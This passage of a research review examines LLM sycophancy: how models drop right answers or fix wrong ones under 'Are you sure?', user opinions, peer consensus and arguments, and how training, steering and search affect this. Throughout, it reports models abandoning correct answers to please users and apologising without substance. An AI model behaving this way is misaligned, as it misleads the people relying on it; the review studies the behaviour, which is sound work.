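They also combine the results into a score that gives 2 points for a right answer kept, 1 for any change between right and wrong, and 0 for two wrong answers, so a harmful change counts the same as a helpful one. The score equals the average of the accuracies before and after the challenge, though they present it as a measure of the whole pattern of changes. GPT-5.2's score of 50 after "Are you sure?" is the average of 66.5 and 33.5. A model that got half the questions right and never changed an answer would also score 50.

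### Reworking an answer and giving it up

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran each conversation twice, once with the user's objection and once with that line deleted, and counted only the difference as the objection's effect. They ran about 760,000 of these replays on eleven commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

Researchers used 240 short moral dilemmas to compare how models responded to users who stated the opposite opinion and users who only disputed the model's answer. The models' rankings under the two kinds of message were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild dispute. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 3 and 15 points. Either model could therefore appear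 steadier in a test that used only one kind of message, depending on which kind it was.

Moral verdicts have no answer key, so Huang and Zhang also gave six models an arithmetic task. The model tracked two counters through several updates and judged whether one of them finished past a given threshold. Challenges had opposite effects on two models from the same company. After a mild dispute, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than right ones, often by working through the steps again. Only 15% of its replies showed such work without a challenge, but 70% to 91% did under most of the polite challenges, and the great majority of those reached the right answer. When given an opposing opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones, mostly without any visible calculation.

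This is good evidence that a challenge can lead a model to correct a mistake. It probably doesn't apply to Alder Falls, because a model can redo a calculation but can't work out a college president's name by reasoning. The arithmetic question also has only two possible answers, so switching from the wrong one always gives the right one.

The number of possible answers explains a good deal of the disagreement between studies. Suppose a model drops 60% of its wrong answers after a challenge and replaces each with one of the other options at random. With two options, it corrects 60% of its errors. With four, it corrects 20%, since only one of the three remaining options is right. With hundreds of plausible names for a president, it corrects almost none. But any right answer the model replaces becomes wrong, however many options there are.

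### When somebody proposes an answer

Two studies come to opposite conclusions about whether models are easier to mislead or to correct. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested four small open models on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. The models changed 15.6% of their right answers to wrong ones when the peers disagreed among themselves, and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. The share of wrong answers they corrected rose only from 32.7% when the peers disagreed to 51.5% when all six were right.

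The comparison exaggerates the contrast. Three of the six divided peers gave the right answer, while the other three each gave a different wrong one, so this group already pushed the model towards the truth. Without any peers, the starting figure would be higher for harm and lower for repairs. The final figures, 62.9% and 51.5%, are much closer together than the increases of 47 and 19 points.

Tran's results with a single user and no peers suggest the opposite. So do those of Gupta and colleagues, who audited an earlier test of sycophancy and ran their own multiple-choice version in which the user named an answer.

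| Model and setting | Right answers lost to a false suggestion | Wrong answers repaired by a true one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, user states an answer (Tran) | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, user objects and states an answer (Tran) | 25% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, user objects and names an option (Gupta and colleagues) | 44% | 78% |
| Qwen3-4B, user objects and names an option (Gupta and colleagues) | 1% | 42% |
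| Qwen2.5-7B, six peers agree (Qu and colleagues) | 96% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, six peers agree (Qu and colleagues) | 80% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B, six peers agree (Qu and colleagues) | 61% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 9B, six peers agree (Qu and colleagues) | 18% | 5% |

Qwen2.5-7B appears in both studies, so a difference in models can't explain all of their disagreement. It gave up 25% or 65% of its right answers when challenged by one user, and nearly all of them when faced with six unanimous peers. The studies also differ in the number of voices, the wording, and whether the questions were open or listed options, and any of these could matter. In the peer experiment, the model followed the group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong. If a chatbot accepts true and false suggestions equally readily, its new answer is about as likely to be right as the suggestion was.

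Accepting more true suggestions than false ones doesn't prove that a model can tell them apart. The true suggestions come on questions the model got wrong, where it may be less certain and accept any name it is offered. Qu and colleagues note that these questions are also probably harder and that an answer with no explanation may not convince the model, which could make it accept fewer true suggestions. To separate recognition from uncertainty, a tester would also have to offer false names after wrong first answers and compare how often the model accepts them with how often it accepts true ones.

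Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, calls the ability to accept correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones "correction selectivity". The benchmark has 600 multiple-choice items and applies three kinds of pressure: doubt, an appeal to authority and an explicit wrong suggestion. Seven widely used assistants differed considerably, and those that changed their answers more readily were not necessarily more selective.

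Arguments can also make models abandon right answers, even when nobody expresses an opinion. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed seven models an argument for a wrong option after they had answered correctly. The prompt described the argument only as reasoning that supported another choice. Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of its right answers, the lowest share, and Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97.3%, the highest. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%. On average, ten-sentence arguments were hardly more effective than one-sentence arguments. The subject mattered more, with models losing an average of 21% of their right answers in elementary mathematics but 63% on questions about global facts. The researchers didn't test whether good arguments correct wrong answers, so these figures measure only the harm.

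### How the design of a test can tip the result

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), an influential benchmark, seems to contradict much of this. It challenged models on maths and medical questions with objections of increasing strength. According to a summary in *PARROT* (2025), a later benchmark, models changed wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse. Plain objections led to the most corrections, while objections with citations led to the most new errors.

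Gupta and colleagues' audit suggests why such totals are hard to interpret. SycEval compares objections made before the model answers with objections made afterward, and attributes the difference to timing. But at the two weakest of its four levels of objection, only the early objection names an answer. When Gupta and colleagues added late objections that also name one, the effect of timing reversed in three of their five comparisons, with models giving in less often to early objections than to late ones.

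The number of corrections a test finds also depends on whether the user names an answer. In the audit, Qwen2.5-3B corrected 12% of its wrong answers after an objection that named no answer and 78% when the user named the right option. Any test that supplies right answers will therefore make challenges look more helpful than "Are you sure?" is. A test with many hard questions will do so too, because it starts with more errors to correct. For that reason, Gupta and colleagues recommend reporting wrong-to-right and right-to-wrong changes separately.

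They also found that results can depend on where testers put the instruction to answer concisely, which is added to make replies easier to grade. When they moved it from the objection to the original question, Llama 3.1 8B lost 42.8% of its right answers instead of 54.7%, while the share of wrong answers it corrected hardly changed. The same move made no detectable difference to Qwen3-4B. Huang and Zhang also found that format mattered. Model rankings under the two kinds of pressure differed greatly in free replies but were more alike when the models had to answer yes or no, partly because pressure made the models say "no" more often whatever the question. Small differences between two published flip rates may therefore come from the tests rather than the models.

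### Seeing its own answer

Models in these experiments keep wrong answers when a user asks again and drop right ones when a user objects. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tried to explain how the same model can do both. People remember the answer they just gave, but a researcher can remove a model's answer from its context and compare the model's confidence with and without that answer visible. If the model is more confident in Okafor when it can see that it already named her, the extra confidence must come from seeing the answer, because it has learned nothing new about the college.

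In tests, Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, and were less likely to change it. The same models gave far more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed with them, which doesn't fit the normal rules for updating a probability.

An invented example shows how these two biases can work together. With its answer hidden, a model gives Okafor an 80% chance and Marsh 20%, which is odds of 4 to 1. An adviser who is right twice as often as wrong suggests Marsh. The odds should fall to 2 to 1, or 67% for Okafor, and the model should keep its answer. Suppose that seeing its own answer raises the model's confidence to 90%, or 9 to 1. If the user merely repeats the question, the model will keep Okafor more firmly than it should. But if the model overweights the opposing advice, treating it as twelve times as likely if Marsh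 is president than if Okafor is, the odds fall to 9 to 12, or 43% for Okafor, and the model switches to Marsh even though it started out overconfident in Okafor.

This partly reconciles the commitment view with the sycophancy view. A model's earlier answer has the most influence when nobody objects, and an objection can outweigh it. Kumaran and colleagues used models that are now old, but Huang and Zhang found something similar in newer ones. They placed a model's less common verdict on a moral dilemma in the conversation, as if the model had just given it. The models then gave their usual verdict only about half as often as they normally did, and less often still if the planted verdict came with reasons. But when the planted verdict was the model's usual one, adding reasons reduced the effect of a fairly confident opposing opinion by only about 3 percentage points on average.

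Nikeghbal and colleagues also found that models gave up right answers more often when told that they had written the argument for the wrong option themselves in an earlier session. The rate rose for all seven models, by 7 points on average and by nearly 19 for Qwen3.5-4B.

Some changes may just return a model to the answer it usually gives. Huang and Zhang inserted a verdict that the model had itself produced, but less often than its usual one. A fairly confident opposing opinion then shifted nine of ten models back towards their usual verdict, by 32 to 77 points more than in conversations without that opinion. The same could happen with a university president's name. If a chatbot gives the correct name, Okafor, in nine fresh conversations out of ten and the outdated name, Marsh, in one, a challenge to Marsh has a good chance of bringing back Okafor. But a chatbot that usually says Marsh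 could return to that name when challenged on a correct answer.

### A test on short factual questions

To settle the question for college presidents, a test would need to compare right and wrong first answers to the same question. Otherwise, the questions with wrong first answers would be harder, and nobody could tell whether difficulty or the challenge caused the result. Testers could choose several hundred colleges for which a current chatbot, without web search, names different people across fresh conversations. For each college, they would collect some conversations that began with the right name and some that began with a wrong one.

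The testers would copy each conversation and continue the copies in different ways. They would repeat the question neutrally, challenge the answer in different wordings without suggesting a name, or suggest either the right name or a wrong one. They would suggest the wrong name after both right and wrong first answers. In half the copies, they would hide the chatbot's first answer. The chatbot would reply without a list of options, and the testers would record every time it switched from one wrong name to another or declined to answer.

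Suppose the chatbot names Okafor in 50% of fresh conversations, Marsh in 30% and Price in 20%. A user whose first answer was Marsh could start a new conversation and get Okafor half the time. If asking "Are you sure?" produced Okafor no more often than that, it would be no more useful than starting over. If it changed Marsh to Okafor 70% of the time but changed Okafor to another name only 10% of the time, it would be changing wrong answers more often than right ones, and a changed answer would deserve more trust than the one it replaced. Colleges for which the chatbot gives the same wrong name every time would need to be counted separately, since Tran's results suggest that challenges that don't suggest a name would correct very few of those errors.

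## Can a model be made both correctable and steady?

A chatbot trained never to change its answer when a user objects would keep the right name, Ruth Okafor, when a mistaken user suggested Thomas Whitfield. But if it first answered Daniel Marsh, it would keep that wrong answer even after the user pasted in the invented college's announcement of Okafor's appointment. A chatbot that always gave way would correct its answer to Okafor in the second case, but it would also switch to Whitfield in the first.

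A better aim is a model that changes its answer in proportion to the evidence. In the table, a model first gives Marsh a 90% chance and Okafor 10%, and each message multiplies Okafor's odds by an invented factor.

| What the user sends | Odds for Okafor multiplied by | Marsh afterwards | Okafor afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 2 | 82% | 18% |
| "I thought it was Ruth Okafor." | 3 | 75% | 25% |
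| The announcement of July 2025 | 1,000 | 1% | 99% |

Only the announcement should change the answer.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that researchers should judge a changed answer by the evidence the model had at the time, not by whether the new answer is right. By that standard, a model would be justified in accepting a convincing forgery that named Whitfield, but not in switching to Okafor because of a user's hunch, even though Okafor is the right answer. Most experiments miss this difference because they count right and wrong answers.

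### What training against pressure costs

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model that learns to resist users also learns to ignore evidence. Four small open models took a two-message test. If the model's first answer was right, the user replied, "I think the answer is", followed by a wrong answer and "Are you sure?" If the first answer was wrong, the user supplied a reference note supporting the right answer.

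Before extra training, the models gave up 17% to 74% of their right answers on average, and they corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong ones when given the notes. When the user presented the same notes as personal opinions, the models corrected only 40% to 56%.

The researchers then trained the models on pairs of replies to make the better reply in each pair more likely. One version of the training rewarded keeping a right answer under pressure, another rewarded accepting evidence, and a third used both kinds of pairs. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B on three of the four question sets, in percentage points.

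| Training | Questions | Right answers lost to pressure | Wrong answers corrected by a note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | Lesser-known people and things | −41.9 | +9.6 |
| Resist pressure | Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 |
| Resist pressure | Maths | −25.9 | −18.3 |
| Accept evidence | Lesser-known people and things | −26.4 | +11.5 |
| Accept evidence | Fact-checking | +4.2 | −12.5 |
| Accept evidence | Maths | +11.7 | +15.0 |
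| Both | Lesser-known people and things | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Both | Fact-checking | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Both | Maths | +11.1 | +7.3 |

In fact-checking, the model trained to resist pressure lost more than half its ability to learn from a note. Training on both goals helped, but it improved both behaviours in only 9 of 16 cases across the four models.

The results are more encouraging for questions about lesser-known people and things, such as a musician's occupation, which are the most similar to a question about a college president. On these questions, training on both goals made three of the four models steadier and more correctable. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, had rarely given way before the training and gave way more often afterwards.

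Every note in the test supported the right answer, so a model that accepted every note would have scored perfectly. In the Alder Falls example, that model would also accept the college's 2014 announcement of Marsh's appointment. The results also don't show how the trained models would respond to "Are you sure?" on its own, because the user always named a wrong answer.

### Steady and stubborn commercial models

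Shapira and colleagues found a similar trade-off between two current Anthropic models. When a user suggested a different answer, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool, the rates were 27% and 98%, respectively. Opus 5 would have looked much better than Sonnet 5 in a test that included only the user's suggestions, but it also accepted credible corrections far less often.

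Sonnet 5's 98% is not clearly better. The model had first answered half the questions correctly, and on those the suggestion was wrong. Sonnet 5 must have given up nearly all its right answers and corrected nearly all its wrong ones, which would have left its accuracy at about 50%. The credible sources were also just descriptions in the prompt, which any user could type. A model that discounts "a textbook says" might still accept the text of the announcement.

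Simple remedies for sycophancy also made the models less correctable. When the researchers gave the models instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user, the models also became less likely to follow reliable sources. Among the billions of stored numbers in two small open models, the researchers found 1,000 that seemed to support giving way to users and set them to zero. The models then gave way less often and performed almost as well on general tasks, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

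When the researchers repeated the search using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 numbers matched those from the original search. When they repeated the original search with new examples of sycophancy, 70% to 85% matched. The two behaviours therefore seem to share part of their mechanism but not all, and better training might separate them.

In another experiment, they told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief influenced the answer about equally in both cases. This counts against the idea that models give way because they work out whom they need to please in each conversation. It doesn't rule out a habit learned from human raters, which could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

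### Why an instruction isn't enough

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) explain why simple instructions have this effect. They had 23 open models answer questions alone, then again after reading that several other models agreed on a different answer. They measured how often a model kept a right answer when its peers were wrong (resistance) and how often it accepted a right answer from its peers (receptivity).

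They tried five instructions that asked for an immediate answer, including one that told the model to change its answer only for a reason it could name. Every instruction that clearly raised resistance also lowered receptivity. The strongest published one, called Reflection, raised resistance by 7.9 points on a broad multiple-choice exam and lowered receptivity by 15.3 points. Without new information, an instruction can make the model favour its own answer or its peers' answer, but it doesn't provide evidence about which is right.

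Reasoning step by step before answering worked better in exam subjects where the models could usually work out the answer, raising resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, it brought the same trade-off as the other instructions. Peers also had the most influence on those questions. When they unanimously gave a wrong answer, they overturned 71% of the models' right answers, or about 60% when the answer was a person's name. The peers were other models, but the explanation should also apply to pressure from a user.

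Some tests may also make the conflict look worse by cutting replies short. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged small open models on multiple-choice questions and varied how much they could write before giving a final answer. With at most 96 tokens (words or pieces of words), Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones, which lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%, which raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. On a second set of questions, the longer limit more than doubled the corrections and left the share of abandoned right answers at 3.6%.

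Lee also tried to make Qwen3-4B steadier by adding a fixed pattern to its internal numbers. The model stopped abandoning right answers, but its correction rate fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. Applying the pattern only where a classifier judged the first answer to be right raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Using the answer key instead raised it by 6.9 points. Most of the difficulty in this experiment was therefore knowing which answers to protect, and the classifier, though fairly good, was not accurate enough to do this well.

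Keeping the reasons for an answer in the conversation can help a model stick to it. In one arithmetic experiment, Huang and Zhang put different texts in Claude Sonnet 4.6's earlier reply. When the reply contained only a correct result, pressure made the model abandon it 17 to 32 percentage points more often. When it contained the full correct working, the increase was only 4 to 6 points. Faulty working also helped the model stick to the wrong answer it led to, though less reliably. Under two kinds of dispute, the model corrected the faulty working in 57% and 38% of its replies, and abandoned the sound working in 6% and 4%. The benefit wasn't clear on a new set of problems.

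When a chatbot answers a question about who a president is, citing a source is the closest equivalent to showing its working. A chatbot that wrote "Ruth Okafor, according to the college's announcement of July 2025" might be less likely to abandon the name when challenged than one that gave only the name. None of these experiments tested this.

### Using the answer from a single message as an anchor

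Chen and colleagues developed a training method for models that cling to their earlier replies. It uses the fact that a model often does better when it receives all the information in one message. The steps are as follows:

1. Divide maths problems into pieces, and collect conversations in which a user supplies the pieces one at a time.
2. Keep the conversations in which the model does worse than it would if it had all the information at once.
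3. Have the model write several new versions of its last reply in each conversation, and give each version a reward.
4. Adjust the model so that versions with higher rewards become more likely.

The reward for each version is

reward = V + S/G

where V is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and G is the number of versions. S measures how likely the original model would have been to write that reply if it had received all the information in one message. (It is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the reply's tokens, so it lies between 0 and 1.) This is the anchor. It pulls the model towards what it would have written without the misleading conversation.

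The researchers tested the trained models on problems that arrived in pieces and on problems that began with wrong facts, which the user then corrected. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 64% to 86% on problems that arrived in pieces and from 67% to 82% on corrected problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only right answers, reached 80% and 84%. Across four small models, adding the anchor changed accuracy after corrections by between −1.4 and +2.0 points compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, so most of the improvement in accepting corrections came from rewarding right answers. The anchor helped more when information arrived in pieces. A version with no answer key performed about as well as the full method.

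The drawbacks were modest. In a comparison using Llama 3.1 8B, maths conversations used about 17% more tokens, and accuracy on maths problems given in a single message fell from 78% to 75%.

The users in these tests always eventually supplied the right facts, so a model could score well by accepting every correction, including "I thought it was Thomas Whitfield." The anchor wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the single message contains everything the user said. If the original model accepted Whitfield when the question and the suggestion were in one message, the anchor would favour that answer. The anchor also can't supply a fact the model never learned.

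### Finding the message that went wrong

A user can escape a bad conversation by starting a new one, but that also discards the useful parts. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, October 2026) introduced Loci, a method that looks for the specific misunderstanding and repairs it.

In an invented example, a graduate asks a chatbot who signed her diploma from Alder Falls. The possible answers are Okafor, Marsh and the provost, Helen Price. The chatbot notes from the conversation that the signer was a president, signed after July 2025 and spoke at graduation. The second note is wrong, because the graduate said "before July 2025". Only Okafor fits all three notes, so the chatbot names her, and the graduate says no.

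Loci now treats each remaining person as a possible explanation. If the answer is Marsh, only the note about the date is wrong. If it is Price, the notes about the presidency and the speech are both wrong. Suppose each note has a 90% chance of being right. Each note that fits a candidate multiplies that candidate's score by 0.9, and each note that conflicts multiplies it by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Marsh scores 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0405, and Price scores 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.00225. Scaled to add up to one, the scores give Marsh about 95% and Price about 5%. The note about the date therefore has about a 95% chance of being wrong, and each of the other two has about a 5% chance.

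A program separate from the chatbot then deletes the most doubtful note if the probability is high, asks the user to confirm it if the probability is moderate, and otherwise lets the conversation continue.

The researchers tested Loci on games of Twenty Questions in which Llama 3.1 8B made its own mistakes. After a wrong guess, Loci needed an average of 8.1 exchanges to reach the right answer, compared with 20.2 for checking the notes from newest to oldest and 41.8 for starting again. Loci also needed 41% fewer exchanges than the model's own attempts to find its mistakes, when both methods asked the user about each suspect note. Its advantage was smaller on requests such as finding a cheap hotel in a particular area, where starting again was fairly easy (2.6 exchanges compared with 3.2).

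Each confirmation requires an extra message from the user, and deleting a sound note can take several more. Loci also needs a complete list of possible answers, which a chatbot may not have for the staff of a college it hardly knows. More seriously, Loci assumes the user is always right. It gives any name the user rejects a probability of zero, so if the user rejected Okafor by mistake, Loci would never suggest her again. The researchers tested it only with users who had a fixed goal and answered confirmation questions reliably. Loci repairs misunderstandings of what the user wants, which is a different problem from a false belief about who is president.

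### Rewarding abstention and admissions

RLAAR, a training method that Ming Li proposed in 2025, rewards a model for right answers and for abstaining when the user hasn't yet supplied enough information. Chen and colleagues compared RLAAR with their anchors by dividing a model's score when information came in pieces by its score when everything came at once. The ratio was 0.55 for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, 0.76 with RLAAR, 0.74 with anchors, and 0.77 with anchors and an instruction to abstain. Chen and colleagues took the RLAAR figures from Li's own work, so small differences mean little.

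This kind of abstention solves only part of the problem. "Who is the president of Alder Falls College?" is already a complete question, so a model that doesn't know the answer gains nothing by waiting for more of it. It would have to learn to recognise that it lacks the fact, which Kalai and colleagues' penalties for errors would encourage. The comparison also doesn't show how many of the questions the models declined they could have answered. Tran's experiment suggests that the number could be large, since just offering the option made a model withdraw many right answers.

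Rewarding admissions of error has a similar drawback, because a model can easily admit a mistake it didn't make. In Lee's tests, OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies with a phrase such as "You're right" or "I apologize", yet it abandoned only about 20% of its right answers. A reward for apologetic wording would encourage more apologies that don't change the answer. Developers would have to reward the model for withdrawing Marsh and penalise it for withdrawing Okafor, which requires knowing the right answer during training. None of the experiments here tested such a reward.

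A model that rightly refuses to change its answer also has to make the refusal clear. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, replies to requests for information averaged 47 lines, and only two or three of those lines objected to the user's mistake. English-speaking participants rated the false statement as inaccurate 29% of the time after reading an indirect objection, and only 47% of the time even when the reply said outright that the statement was false. Results for German speakers were similar, but Chinese speakers responded differently.

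### Searching again after an objection

An objection could also prompt the chatbot to look for evidence. If a user writes "Are you sure?" about Marsh, the chatbot could search for recent news of a change of president, open the college's page, check its date, and then keep or replace his name. It would not have to choose between its memory and the user, because the page would be better evidence than either.

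Three studies indirectly support this approach. In Tran's experiments, a sentence containing the answer corrected most of the errors that remained after other follow-ups. The frontier models that Shapira and colleagues tested were especially responsive to an answer returned by a lookup tool. Search also considerably reduced the rate of unsupported claims in the research and medical conversations that Fan and colleagues studied.

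A chatbot that responds to search results can still be misled. Most of Shapira and colleagues' models followed a user who reported a tool's answer nearly as readily as they followed the tool itself. A chatbot might therefore defer to a user who wrote "I looked it up and it says Whitfield" as much as to a real search. The real search could also return an old page about Marsh, and each search takes time and costs money. None of these studies made a chatbot search again after an objection, so we don't know how often outdated pages would make it abandon a right name. A fair test would include colleges that had recently changed presidents and users who objected to right answers as well as wrong ones.

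### Whether the problem can be solved

In *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will*, O'Brien (August 2023) quoted two sharply different forecasts about hallucination. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said, "This isn't fixable," and blamed a mismatch between the technology and its proposed uses. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told an audience in India that June that the problem would be in "a much, much better place" within a year and a half or two years, and that by then "we won't still talk about these."

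Altman's deadline fell between the end of 2024 and the middle of 2025, and progress by then was uneven. In the Washington State University study, the free version of ChatGPT improved only slightly between 2024 and 2025, and most models still gave more wrong answers than right ones on AA-Omniscience in November 2025. By September 2026 the best models did far better on that test, though they still made many errors. "Much better" now fairly describes the leading models, but they improved later than Altman predicted, and he was wrong that people would stop talking about hallucinations.

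Bender's forecast is harder to judge because it contains several claims. If "fixable" means that a general chatbot never states a falsehood, nothing from 2026 proves her wrong. But a chatbot whose errors fall far enough can be useful for some purposes without being perfect.

She also said that when a model's text turns out to be correct, "that is by chance." Later experiments make this hard to accept literally. Models that give the same answer repeatedly tend to be right more often, and researchers have changed whether a model answers by altering its internal signs of recognition. Bender may have meant that a system trained to predict text isn't directly trained to tell the truth. That describes pretraining reasonably well, but it leaves out later training that rewards right answers and search that supplies documents.

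Her most successful prediction was that, as models improved, their remaining errors would probably be on obscure topics, where readers are less likely to notice them. The University of Arizona researchers found that all seven of their models were more susceptible to false statements on obscure topics, and Hussain and Nielbo's models were easiest to mislead about claims they were least able to check. Naming the wrong president of a small college is this kind of error, since few readers would recognise it.
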